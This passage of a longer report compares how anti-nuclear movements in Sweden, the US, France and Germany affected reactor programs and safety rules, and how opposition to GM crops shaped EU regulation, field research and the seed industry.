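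The combination of openness and capacity predicts how a movement will behave and what it will achieve. Sweden was open and had high capacity, so opponents could work through parties and elections and might change national policy. The United States was open but had low capacity, which favored lobbying, hearings and lawsuits that delayed projects. In France, which was closed and had high capacity, opponents had to protest from outside and could expect to achieve little. West Germany was also closed, but its government had trouble carrying out its plans, so protest could still obstruct them.

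Kitschelt points out a problem with the rival explanation that governments protected nuclear power where they had no strong oil companies to rely on. It fits France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries and both retreated from nuclear power. Dependence on imported energy doesn't explain the difference either. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* puts it at 58% for Germany and 75% for France. Both countries were heavily dependent, but the dispute went in opposite directions.

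### A test in 18 countries

Four countries are too few to test so many explanations. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb studied 18 industrial democracies, including several that other researchers had mostly ignored because those countries never built a reactor. For each country, he counted the reactors that the industry intended to have before Chernobyl and calculated the share that it never completed or had to give up.

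Kolb compared this share with eight conditions: the movement's goal, its strength, conflict over nuclear power within and between political parties, public opinion, electoral volatility, population, dependence on imported energy, and the openness of political institutions. His index of openness runs from 0 to 12, with points for a strong parliament, federalism, a second chamber, referendums, judicial review and a large number of parties. He measured each relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation between −1 and 1 that reflects how often, in a pair of countries, the one ranking higher on one measure also ranks higher on the other.

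The movement's goal made a large difference. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had no nuclear plants when opposition began, and none of them built one. Across all 18 countries, failed programs were also associated with party conflict (0.63) and hostile public opinion (0.57), but hardly with open institutions (0.11). When Kolb removed those four countries, the figure for open institutions rose to 0.51, while the figures for public opinion and party conflict fell to 0.43 and 0.59, respectively.

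Kolb attributes the change to the money already spent. A government that has invested little in nuclear power can drop it to avoid a fight, but one that has paid for reactors will defend them, and its opponents then need courts, state governments or referendums to obstruct it. This can happen even after a reactor is built. Austria finished one at Zwentendorf in 1978, but voters rejected it in a referendum that year by 50.5% to 49.5%, and it never started operating.

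Movement strength had no statistically significant relationship with the outcome in either group. Kolb scored the French and West German movements as the joint strongest, but the French one achieved almost nothing. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a more recent chapter on Western Europe, also argues that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

Kolb's measure of the movements' success includes reactors that utilities cancelled when demand for electricity fell, which probably inflates the American figure in particular. Several of the conditions also occur together, and with only 18 countries he could not reliably separate their effects. Party conflict may itself result from protest, as Kolb suggests. If so, the strength of a movement matters more than his correlations imply.

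There is also a disagreement about how to classify the countries.

| Country | Openness, Kitschelt | Capacity, Kitschelt | Openness from 0 to 12, Kolb | Intended reactors not realized, Kolb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Closed | High | 1 | 0% |
| Sweden | Open | High | 2 | 7.6% |
| West Germany | Closed | Low | 8 | 34% |
| United States | Open | Low | 8 | 40% |

Kolb scores West Germany as high as the United States, and Sweden almost as low as France. The last column follows Kitschelt's ranking of capacity but not his ranking of openness. Kolb's openness index gives points for federalism and judicial review, which let outsiders take part in decisions but also block them, so it partly measures low capacity.

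Kriesi argues in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* that the features that open a state to outsiders also make it weak, and he sorts states simply into weak and strong. Opponents in a weak state can often veto a project but seldom get a new policy, because a weak state has trouble carrying one out. A strong state could carry out the policy they want but can also refuse it. This is discouraging for campaigns that want safety oversight, because oversight requires a state to inspect and enforce for decades.

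### Lawsuits and occupied sites

Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, found roughly comparable amounts of antinuclear litigation in France, West Germany and the United States, and much less in Sweden. Kitschelt was therefore wrong to expect that opponents in France, with its closed political system, would rely less on the courts. Hilson, in *Critiquing Kitschelt*, argues that this error invalidates Kitschelt's explanation of why movements choose to sue. His explanation of movements' results holds up better, because similar numbers of lawsuits had very different effects. Boyle concludes that litigation became critical to changing national policy only in West Germany.

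The difference began with the courts, which could examine more in West Germany than in France. West German law allowed a license only if the builder had taken every precaution that current science and technology made necessary, a standard that Kolb traces to a 1976 amendment. This open-ended test let administrative judges decide whether a plant was safe enough. France had no nuclear energy statute, only regulations and decrees, so its courts mostly considered whether officials had followed correct procedure. French groups sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981, and nearly every case failed.

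German judges also became more willing to halt nuclear projects once politicians disagreed about them. They had unanimously rejected the early lawsuits, but in 1977 they suspended construction at Brokdorf, Grohnde, Esenshamm and Mülheim-Kärlich. The Brokdorf court asked how it could identify the public interest when politicians contradicted one another about it.

These victories were mostly temporary. Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear license, though the Mülheim-Kärlich plant later became the one German exception. The lawsuits had more effect by delaying construction and making licensing officials more cautious. Officials began to examine every objection that a judge might later raise, which lengthened reviews. Kolb cites a 1981 German estimate that nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and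 would have cost 6.1 if court orders and new safety requirements had not delayed construction.

Protest at building sites had a similarly uneven effect. In West Germany, opponents occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl for most of 1975, and the utility never built it. Violent clashes at Brokdorf in late 1976 put nuclear power at the top of the national agenda, and regional branches of both governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, turned against it. In France, between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched in July 1977 against the Superphénix breeder reactor at Creys-Malville. That march also became violent, but there the movement lost public sympathy and the government kept to its nuclear program.

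Kolb attributes the contrast to political parties. French parties argued about who should own the nuclear industry, which suited their usual left-right division. In West Germany, the new Green Party could take seats from the governing parties with a few percent of the vote, and it had frequent opportunities to do so in state elections. After the Socialists won power in France in 1981, they cancelled a disputed plant at Plogoff in Brittany and continued with most of the others. They also introduced local referendums on new plants, but regional authorities could overrule the results.

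### Chernobyl and the reaction to it

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak used the accident to test whether the same event triggers similar protest in different countries. They counted the antinuclear protests reported between 1975 and 1989 in one national newspaper each from West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

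After Chernobyl, protest rose sharply only in West Germany. It rose slightly in France and Switzerland, which had a few large marches, and did not change in the Netherlands. Radiation levels do not explain the difference, because fallout in the first weeks varied more within countries than between them. Some French regions recorded up to 400 times the normal level. German officials near the Rhine told children to keep off the grass, while French officials across the river said the local lettuce was harmless.

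Koopmans and Duyvendak found that the German movement was ready to respond because it was already fighting a planned nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month earlier. The Social Democrats opposed the plant too, and state and local governments contradicted the federal government's reassurances by closing playgrounds and banning fresh vegetables. In France, no major party or other level of government contradicted officials in this way. The Dutch government, facing an election, postponed its decision on new reactors, which left the movement there without a target.

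Koopmans and Duyvendak also argue that public opinion is more a result of a movement's success than a cause of it. In 1978, French people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable outnumbered those who found it worthwhile by 2 percentage points. By 1987, with the reactors built, those who found it worthwhile led by 3 points. Over the same years, opponents' lead in West Germany grew from 11 to 19 points, and in Denmark a 3-point lead for supporters became a 49-point lead for opponents. Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that people stop seeing something as a problem when they cannot change it.

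The Danish case partly contradicts them. Kolb reports that Prime Minister Anker Jørgensen halted the country's nuclear plans in August 1976 after seeing polls that showed strong opposition. This was two years before the first survey in their comparison. Opinion and policy probably influenced each other. The evidence better supports their narrower claim that an accident helps a movement that already has members, allies and something specific to oppose.

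### Sweden's referendum and reversal

Opposition entered Swedish politics through the antinuclear Center Party, whose leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976 in a coalition with two parties that supported nuclear power. The coalition compromised on a 1977 law that forbade owners to load fuel into a new reactor until they had shown how they would dispose of the waste safely. The coalition broke up over nuclear power in 1978, and after the accident at Three Mile Island the Social Democrats agreed to a referendum.

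Swedish voters in March 1980 had three choices, all promising an eventual end to nuclear power. According to Kirchhof, about 40% chose an immediate phase-out, which in practice meant closing the reactors within ten years. The other two options, which together won a majority, let the industry finish the plants it had started. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out. As a result, Sweden first went from 6 working reactors to 12, which is why Kolb's figure for unrealized reactors is so low.

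Parliament dropped the deadline in 1997, but the government still made the owner close two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, one in 1999 and the other in 2005. In 2010 Parliament allowed companies to replace old reactors with new ones. Four more reactors closed between 2015 and 2020, largely because electricity was cheap and the regulator had ordered expensive new cooling systems after the Fukushima accident. High energy prices and climate policy then strengthened support for nuclear power. In 2023 Parliament voted to remove the limit of ten reactors, and in 2025 it approved state loans and price guarantees for new ones.

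Of the movements Kitschelt compared, Sweden's had the easiest access to national decisions. It won a promise with a deadline 30 years away, which required very little of the politicians of 1980 and which later parliaments were free to break.

### Germany's exit

The anti-nuclear movement won Germany's first phase-out after entering government through the Greens, who joined a federal coalition with the Social Democrats in 1998. A 2002 law capped how much more electricity each reactor could produce, with enough left for the newest to run until about 2022. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative-led coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

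On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Three days later, Merkel suspended the extension and ordered that the oldest German reactors be taken offline. On March 27, the Greens overtook the Social Democrats in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, and then led its government. That summer, the federal parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Russia cut gas supplies after invading Ukraine, so the last three reactors were kept running until April 15, 2023.

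*Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a Colorado College study of Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima, notes that Britain, France and the United States did little beyond reviewing the safety of their plants. The accident had revealed nothing new about German reactors. But Germany had a phase-out plan less than ten years old, an antinuclear party that was gaining votes, and an election two weeks away. Fukushima triggered the decision, and closure was the obvious response because of four decades of organized opposition.

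### The harm from replacing the reactors

Closing a reactor removes the risk of an accident there, but other plants must replace its electricity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the consequences in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a 2019 working paper revised and published in 2022. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict each plant's output under given conditions. They compared output with and without the closures, and estimated how many deaths the additional air pollution would cause.

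Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The working paper estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year and a total cost of about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from those deaths. The published version put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion. In both versions, the cost was well above the estimated benefit from fewer nuclear accidents and less waste.

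These deaths are modeled, and the total depends on how dangerous small increases in pollution are and on the value placed on a life. If 70% of $12 billion comes from 1,100 deaths, each death is valued at about $7.6 million. A comparison with reactors running indefinitely overstates the harm caused by the decision after Fukushima, because several of the reactors that stopped in 2011 would have closed within a few years under the 2002 law.

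Supporters of the phase-out object that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power that the estimates assume would have happened anyway. If they are right, the net cost could be lower than estimated. But if the reactors had kept running, the same wind and solar plants could have replaced coal instead. Another objection is that averages understate the danger of a rare disaster that could force a whole region to evacuate. How much weight to give that danger is partly a judgment about values, although Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha argue that the risk would have to be far greater than experts believe to justify the cost of the phase-out.

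A rule that lowers one risk can therefore raise another, and the second may be larger. Organized opposition makes this mistake more likely when it focuses on a single technology, because nobody campaigns as hard against whatever replaces it. Germany decided to leave nuclear power by 2022 and only later set 2038 as the final date for coal. Fewer people would have died from air pollution if it had phased out coal first. Germany also imported electricity from French reactors, so some of the nuclear risk moved to France.

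### Blocking power and safety rules

Opponents' ability to block reactors explains much of the difference in how many each country built, but far less of the difference in how strictly each country regulated them. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, reactor owners in Sweden, West Germany and France installed filtered vents, which release pressure from a damaged reactor while trapping most of the radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered requiring such filters after Fukushima and decided against it. French plants got the filters even though French opponents had the least power to stop a plant and American opponents had many opportunities to obstruct one.

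Blocking power did improve safety when the law tied it to a specific requirement. The Swedish law of 1977 led the industry to develop one of the world's most advanced plans for nuclear waste, and the government approved a permanent underground repository in 2022. West Germany imposed a similar condition in the late 1970s, which contributed to the five-year halt in construction licenses. Opponents' blocking power forced the government to promise a solution for the waste, but Germany still has no permanent site for its most radioactive waste, partly because local opponents fought the proposed one at Gorleben for decades.

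France's closed system gave outsiders little means of checking the work of the engineers who regulated nuclear safety. The regulator began in 1973 as an office inside the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and did not become an independent authority until 2006. Its engineers could still impose strict standards, and in 2012 the authority ordered protected emergency power and cooling for every French plant. After officials played down the fallout from Chernobyl, French citizens founded their own radiation laboratory. The 2006 law that made the regulator independent also gave the public a right to information about nuclear safety.

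## Genetically modified crops in the European Union

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by changing a plant's DNA in the laboratory, usually adding genes from another species. Most commercial GM crops either survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. The first large shipments reached the European Union (EU) in 1996, and by the end of 1998 the EU had stopped approving new GM products. Opponents of GM crops had no accident like Three Mile Island or Chernobyl to point to, but they could pressure shops as well as governments, and the shops gave in first.

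### The growth of opposition

EU law had required a risk assessment of each GM product since 1990. In practice, according to *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech* (Levidow, 2009), the European Commission (the EU's executive) promoted the crops as a way to compete with American farming, and critics had to show that a product was dangerous. In 1996 the EU allowed imports of a Monsanto soybean that tolerates the company's own weedkiller. The beans needed no label and arrived mixed with ordinary soy, so shoppers could not avoid them.

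The trigger event was the British government's announcement in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The cattle had caught BSE from feed that contained animal remains. Officials had told the public for years that beef was safe, and a 1997 European Parliament report accused the Commission of covering up the problem to protect the beef market. The crisis discredited the authorities who were now vouching for genetically modified soy, even though it did not involve genetic modification.

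American shipments arrived that autumn. On November 1, the French newspaper *Libération* ran the headline "Alerte au soja fou" ("Mad soya alert"), and Greenpeace activists in rubber dinghies delayed ships at several ports. In January 1997 the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize called Bt 176, although most member states opposed it. Some national experts feared that an antibiotic-resistance gene in the maize could spread to bacteria that infect people.

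France reversed its position on Bt 176, a genetically modified maize, twice in 1997. According to *The GMO case in France* (Kuntz, 2014), the government had recommended the maize for approval, but in February it refused to let farmers grow it. The head of its risk assessment committee resigned the next day. A new government allowed the maize that November. Kuntz, a plant biologist who strongly criticizes the anti-GMO movement, argues that an earlier scandal over HIV-contaminated blood had made French politicians unwilling to defend any technology that the press called risky.

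Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and small farmers' organizations led the campaign to keep GM crops out of Europe. Consumer groups joined them but mostly asked for labels and stricter testing. Safety was not always the main concern. Dominique Voynet, the Green politician who became France's environment minister in 1997, said that GM crops were primarily a problem of farm policy and of farmers' independence from large companies.

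Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, but only from 22% to 25% in the Netherlands, according to surveys compiled in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach Us* (Mohorčich, 2018). Opposition was already 69% in Austria in 1996, so the campaigners did not create all of it. But rejection was not inevitable, since British shoppers in the mid-1990s readily bought a tomato paste whose label advertised that it came from genetically altered tomatoes.

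### Why supermarkets moved first

In March 1998 Iceland Foods, a British supermarket chain, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Nearly every major supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Western Europe soon made a similar promise.

The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro attribute this speed to the structure of the food trade. After two decades of mergers, a few large chains controlled much of Europe's grocery market. They competed on the quality of their food, so each could lose customers to a rival that advertised itself as GM-free. Each also bought enough to make manufacturers change their recipes, and manufacturers then asked grain traders for unmodified crops. Farmers outside Europe began to avoid GM seed because they feared losing European buyers.

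Supermarkets also gave up very little by dropping GM ingredients, which made food no tastier and hardly any cheaper for shoppers. Unmodified soy and maize were still available, so supermarkets did not need the biotechnology companies, which depended on them for business. A supermarket could simply change its orders, while a regulator that wanted to refuse a product had to find evidence of risk, persuade other governments and expect a challenge in court.

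Similar campaigns achieved much less in the United States. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, conclude that the British movement effectively closed its national market to GM food while the American one had a negligible impact. American retailers were less concentrated than the companies that processed and handled food, so pressure on them did not spread as easily to suppliers. Still, Mohorčich credits American activists with helping to end sales of a GM potato after fast-food and catering companies became worried about their french fries. The comparison between the two countries cannot separate the effect of the food trade's structure from the effect of mad cow disease, which had not yet appeared in American cattle.

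The supermarkets' promises covered ingredients that shoppers might notice. But Europe kept importing large amounts of GM soy as animal feed, and shops sold the resulting meat and milk without a GM label. Much of the cultivation that Europeans opposed therefore took place in North and South America instead.

### How governments blocked approvals without a ban

Under the 1990 law, a company applied to one member state. If that state's authority supported the application, the Commission sent it to the other states, which had 60 days to object. A single unresolved objection sent the decision to a committee of member states, which could approve the product only by qualified majority, a system that gives larger countries more votes. If the committee did not approve the product, the decision passed to the countries' ministers. If they reached no decision within three months, the Commission could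 approve the product itself.

Opponents first used national governments' power to object to applications. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg challenged applications or asked for more data, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave them scientific papers and introduced them to sympathetic scientists. Denmark objected to every weedkiller-tolerant crop because the assessments ignored how the crop would change farmers' weedkiller use over many years. One activist told Schurman and Munro that companies' applications were sketchy and easy to criticize. By 1998 the requests for information had almost stopped the approval system, and that October the EU issued its last approvals for more than five years.

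Ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg made the halt explicit in June 1999, when they declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules, including rules on labeling and tracing GM products. An approval needed 62 of the 87 votes. These five countries held 30, so the other members could cast at most 57.

The Commission could have approved a product when ministers failed to agree, but it stopped putting products forward. This made the moratorium effective even though no law established it. Companies could still apply, and earlier approvals remained valid. Spanish farmers, for example, kept growing about 25,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize.

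CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects* reports that the Commission later suggested resuming approvals before the tracing rules were ready, but that some member states resisted. Blocking new products therefore gave opponents bargaining power over the next law. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when ministers failed to agree on a variety of sweet corn and the Commission approved it alone.

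### The rules that followed

Directive 2001/18, which replaced the 1990 law in October 2002, covers the release of GM organisms into the environment. Companies must assess immediate, indirect and long-term effects, including those of any changes in farming that the crop causes. This was close to what Denmark had demanded. Approvals last at most ten years, and companies must monitor a crop after farmers start growing it. The directive also required the EU to phase out antibiotic-resistance genes that might endanger health or the environment.

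Two regulations from 2003 added rules for food and animal feed. One made the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which the EU had founded in 2002 after the mad cow crisis, responsible for scientific assessment. It also required labels on food and feed made from GM crops, even when no modified DNA remains, with an exception for accidental traces of up to 0.9%. The other regulation required businesses to record where they bought and sold GM products and to keep the records for five years.

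Lucht's *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (2015) notes that the EU had approved more than 60 GM crops for import as food or feed, but shoppers in most member states could find almost no products labeled as GM because supermarkets had decided not to stock them. Consumer groups had asked for labels so that people could choose, but the labels made it easier for supermarkets to keep GM products off their shelves.

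The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay, and that several national bans on approved crops were not based on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval for them. The ruling had little effect on EU law because approvals had already resumed.

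National bans continued. Farmers in France planted about 490 hectares of MON810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto, in 2005 and 21,200 in 2007. The French government banned the crop in 2008 after negotiating with environmental groups. EFSA rejected the government's scientific reasons, and courts ruled against the original ban in 2011 and its replacement in 2013. The French parliament then banned the crop by law in 2014.

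In 2015 the EU gave member states a legal way to keep GM crops from being grown on their territory. A government can ask a company to exclude its territory from an application, or ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. It cannot use a reason that contradicts EFSA's environmental assessment. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) reports that 11 of the 28 member states chose to keep cultivation legal. By 2018 only Spain and Portugal were growing GM crops, on about 121,000 hectares, or 0.06% of the world's GM area.

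### Effects on safety

The new law strengthened safety oversight by widening the risk assessment, requiring monitoring and giving the scientific review to EFSA, a body that did not promote the industry. Opponents deserve much of the credit for the stricter assessment, because their governments refused to approve anything until the law changed. Mad cow disease, however, was a more direct cause of EFSA's creation than opposition to modified crops. Labeling does not seem to have displaced safety rules, since the EU adopted both.

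A company seeking approval compares its crop with a nearly identical unmodified variety, usually in field trials. It looks for differences in nutrients, toxins, growth and effects on other species. Since 2013 it has also had to feed most new GM crops to rats for 90 days. These tests have rarely given EFSA reason to oppose a product. *A decade of EU-funded GMO research*, the European Commission's summary of 50 projects from 2001 to 2010, concluded that GM crops are not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones.

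The risks did vary by product. According to Kuntz, later research found that pollen from most insect-resistant maize posed a negligible danger to monarch butterflies, but that the danger from Bt 176 was higher. The Commission had approved Bt 176 against most governments' wishes, although their main objection had been to its antibiotic-resistance gene. The case supports requiring tests of each product, but not treating all GM crops as dangerous.

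Evidence that Europe's stricter rules prevented harm to health is weak. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and Western Europe, where people had eaten much less of it. It found no differences that it could attribute to GM food. A comparison of whole populations could miss a small effect, and companies may have abandoned risky products because they expected strict reviews. But the comparison would probably have shown a large benefit from the European rules if there had been one.

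Member states' votes have seldom followed the scientific opinions. The Commission reported in 2015 that it had approved GM food and feed under the 2003 regulation without the support of the committee of member states. Governments had usually reached no qualified majority for or against, so the Commission followed EFSA's opinion and approved the product. Between 2014 and 2019, the European Parliament passed 36 non-binding resolutions objecting to GM approvals.

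EFSA's advice largely determined which genetically modified crops Europeans could import, but politics determined which ones they could grow. A maize called 1507 received a favorable EFSA opinion for cultivation in 2005. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application, and 19 of 28 governments opposed approval in February 2014. They did not have enough votes to reject the maize, but the Commission still did not approve it. By 2018 the EU had granted 99 approvals for food and 100 for feed, but only 3 for cultivation, according to Ichim. Safety does not explain this difference, because the scientific opinions did not differ in the same way.

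### Effects on research

Developers must test a GM crop outdoors before selling it, so applications for field trials are a useful measure of research. In the EU, these applications fell by 76% in three years.

| Period | Applications for GM plant trials in the EU |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 254 |
| 2001 | 61 |
| 2002 | about 33 |
| 2014 to 2018 | about 10 a year |

The first three figures come from GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a reprint of a 2003 *Nature Biotechnology* article, and the last comes from Ichim. The United States received 900 to 1,100 notifications a year in the early 2000s, but it counts each year of a trial separately, while European applications covered 2.6 years on average. The 61 European applications from 2001 would count as about 160 under the American method, still far fewer than in the United States.

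*A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) attributes the fall mainly to the moratorium. The evidence for this is good: trials fell as approvals stopped, American trials did not collapse, and companies gave similar reasons. In a Commission survey, two-thirds of large companies said they had canceled at least one GM project. The most common reasons were unclear law, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. About 22% of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason, according to *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (Times Higher Education, 2003).

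Opposition does not explain all of the decline. Trials of crops with altered starch, oils or other qualities also became less common in the United States, which suggests these crops were hard to develop or sell. Large companies submitted about 65% of European applications and small ones only 6%, so most of the lost trials were from large companies. But Lheureux and Menrad expected small companies to recover less easily, because those companies had already cut their GM research. Approval costs also affected small and large seed companies differently.

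Applications recovered somewhat after the moratorium and then fell again, by 89% over the eight years to 2018. The evidence that opposition caused this second fall is more mixed. National bans had removed much of the market, and in 2013 Monsanto withdrew most of its requests to grow new GM crops in the EU. But farmers in Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia gave up GM maize voluntarily, and Ichim mentions crop prices, the number of pests and administrative rules among the reasons. Spain also had few applications, even though it still allowed trials.

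Activists also destroyed crop trials. In 2001, a French court ordered the agriculture ministry to name the municipalities that had hosted trials the year before, and the ministry then published locations regularly. This made trials easier to find, and activists destroyed 25 in the summer of 2003. Doherty and Hayes (2012) found that French activists mostly destroyed crops openly, while British activists usually did so in secret.

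By 2010, Kuntz had listed more than 70 attacks on academic and government research in France, Germany, Britain and Switzerland, according to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010). He raised the total to about 80 in a 2012 article. Universities and public institutes appeared about 330 times as applicants in the EU between 1991 and 2001, so attacks on this scale may have damaged a substantial share of their work, although the two counts cover different years and countries. Many of the ruined experiments were meant to test the safety of GM crops, so the attacks also deprived regulators of evidence.

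France's agricultural research institute planned a trial of virus-resistant grapevines in Colmar with a committee that included critics of GM crops, but activists still destroyed the trial in 2009. According to *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, 65 activists pulled up the restarted trial in August 2010, and the institute gave up the research. France's last GM trial, of poplar trees, ended in 2013.

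Changes in spending are harder to trace than changes in field trials. The EU spent about €200 million on the 50 safety projects of 2001 to 2010, so public money for studying GM crops did not disappear. But *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Italy, public and private funding for developing them gradually fell to nothing as the national debate made support politically damaging. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Thomas and Rao, 2009) examined six German drug companies during an earlier campaign against genetic engineering in the 1980s. It found that protest made investment seem less certain, but only some of the companies moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany.

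Some research moved abroad. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing crops solely for the European market. It blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. Ricroch and colleagues report that French researchers and companies moved trials to Britain and Argentina. These moves are more clearly linked to opposition than the worldwide cuts in agricultural investment that some large companies made in the late 1990s. Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food* connects those cuts to protest as well, but low crop prices and company mergers also contributed.

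### Gene editing and the 2026 regulation

Gene editing changed the dispute because it can alter a plant without leaving foreign DNA in it. The best-known method, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen point, and the plant's repair of the cut then produces a mutation. Breeders had for decades used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and the 2001 directive exempted the resulting plants because of their long record of safe use.

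Nine French organizations asked France's highest administrative court to end an exemption from GM crop rules for weedkiller-tolerant plants that breeders had made through mutation. The court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2018 that the exemption did not cover newer methods such as gene editing. Edited plants therefore needed the same approval as other GM crops, including for field trials. *European Court of Justice ruling regarding new genetic engineering methods scientifically justified* (Gelinsky and Hilbeck, 2018) defended the decision. Critics objected that two plants with identical DNA could fall under different rules because of how breeders had made them.

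The ruling extended the movement's earlier victory to a new technology without another mass campaign, because the 2001 law regulated the method of making a plant as well as the result. A few edited crops were still grown in European fields. Testbiotech's *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering* (2025) counted about 60 authorized trials in the EU since 2016.

Public concern seemed to be declining by then. Ichim reports that 63% of EU citizens were worried about GM ingredients in 2005 and 27% in 2019. The real decline was probably smaller, because the earlier survey asked about each food risk separately and the later one asked people to choose the risks that concerned them most. Farm and food organizations also campaigned for change, and the Commission proposed a new law in 2023.

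The European Parliament gave its final approval to the law on June 17, 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) identifies it as Regulation 2026/1388. The law divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once an authority has checked that a plant qualifies, the law treats it like a conventional plant and requires no GM risk assessment. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and approval.

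Opponents kept some protections. At Parliament's request, plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. These were the main types of GM crop that Europeans fought in the 1990s, and Denmark had objected to the weedkiller-tolerant ones from the start. Organic farmers may not use edited plants from either category. The older GM rules still cover farm animals and microorganisms.

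The movement clearly lost on labeling. Seed from category 1 plants needs a label, but food made from them does not, so shoppers will not be able to recognize it and the movement will find it harder to organize pressure on supermarkets. A statement published in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. A coalition of 30 farm and food organizations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026).

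The regulation will apply from 2028, two years after it enters into force. Changing the law may not be enough to bring field research back. Italy began allowing trials of gene-edited plants again in 2023. But vandals have since destroyed trials of edited rice and grapevines run by researchers at the universities of Milan and Verona, according to Öko-Progressives Netzwerk's *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research*.

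## Approval costs and concentration in the genetically modified seed industry

Seed markets became more concentrated after GM crops arrived, but approval costs explain little of the later mergers. Patents, research spending and the advantages of selling seeds together with chemicals explain them better. Critics of the campaign against GM crops often say that it handed the seed market to the large companies it opposed, because protest made approval so expensive that only a few companies could afford it. Approval costs did discourage work on minor crops.

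### Market shares and mergers

The best public figures are for the United States, which adopted GM corn, soybeans and cotton in the late 1990s. *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness* (MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie, 2023), a study for the US Department of Agriculture, lists each company's share of these markets.

| Seed market | Two largest companies, 2000 to 2003 | Two largest companies, 2018 to 2020 |
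|---|---|---|
| Corn | 47% | 72% |
| Soybeans | 42% | 66% |
| Cotton | 83% | 66% |

Most of the change in corn came early. Monsanto tripled its share within a decade, largely by buying other seed companies, and by 2008–2011 it and DuPont together had about 65% of the market. In cotton, the largest share held by any one company fell from 70% at the start of the period to 38% at the end.

Worldwide figures are less reliable. Farm Action, which campaigns against corporate concentration, puts the top four companies' share of global seed sales at 51% in *Agricultural System Concentration Data* (2024). *New evidence on market concentration*, a chapter of a 2018 OECD study, warns that such totals often undercount small companies and give extra weight to the United States, where seed is expensive.

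In 2015, six companies dominated the world market for seeds and farm chemicals. Dow Chemical and DuPont announced a merger that December and later combined their farm businesses as Corteva. The Chinese state-owned company ChemChina bought Syngenta of Switzerland for $43 billion in 2017, and the German company Bayer completed its purchase of Monsanto in 2018. Bayer sold most of its seed business to BASF, the sixth company, because competition authorities required the sale. These deals left four large companies, of which only Corteva was American.

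MacDonald and colleagues report that as the seed market consolidated, seed prices for the main GM crops rose by 463% between 1990 and 2020, while crop prices rose by 56%. The seed also improved, and they cite an estimate that farmers received 44% of the economic gain from modified corn and soybeans. The OECD's *New evidence on the effects of concentration in seed markets* found no strong evidence that concentration raised prices or slowed the introduction of new varieties.

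### Estimates of the cost of approval

Regulators approve a GM trait, a genetic change that gives a plant a property such as insect resistance. Breeders can then cross the approved trait into many varieties. Companies seldom publish their approval costs, so estimates depend heavily on who asked and what they counted.

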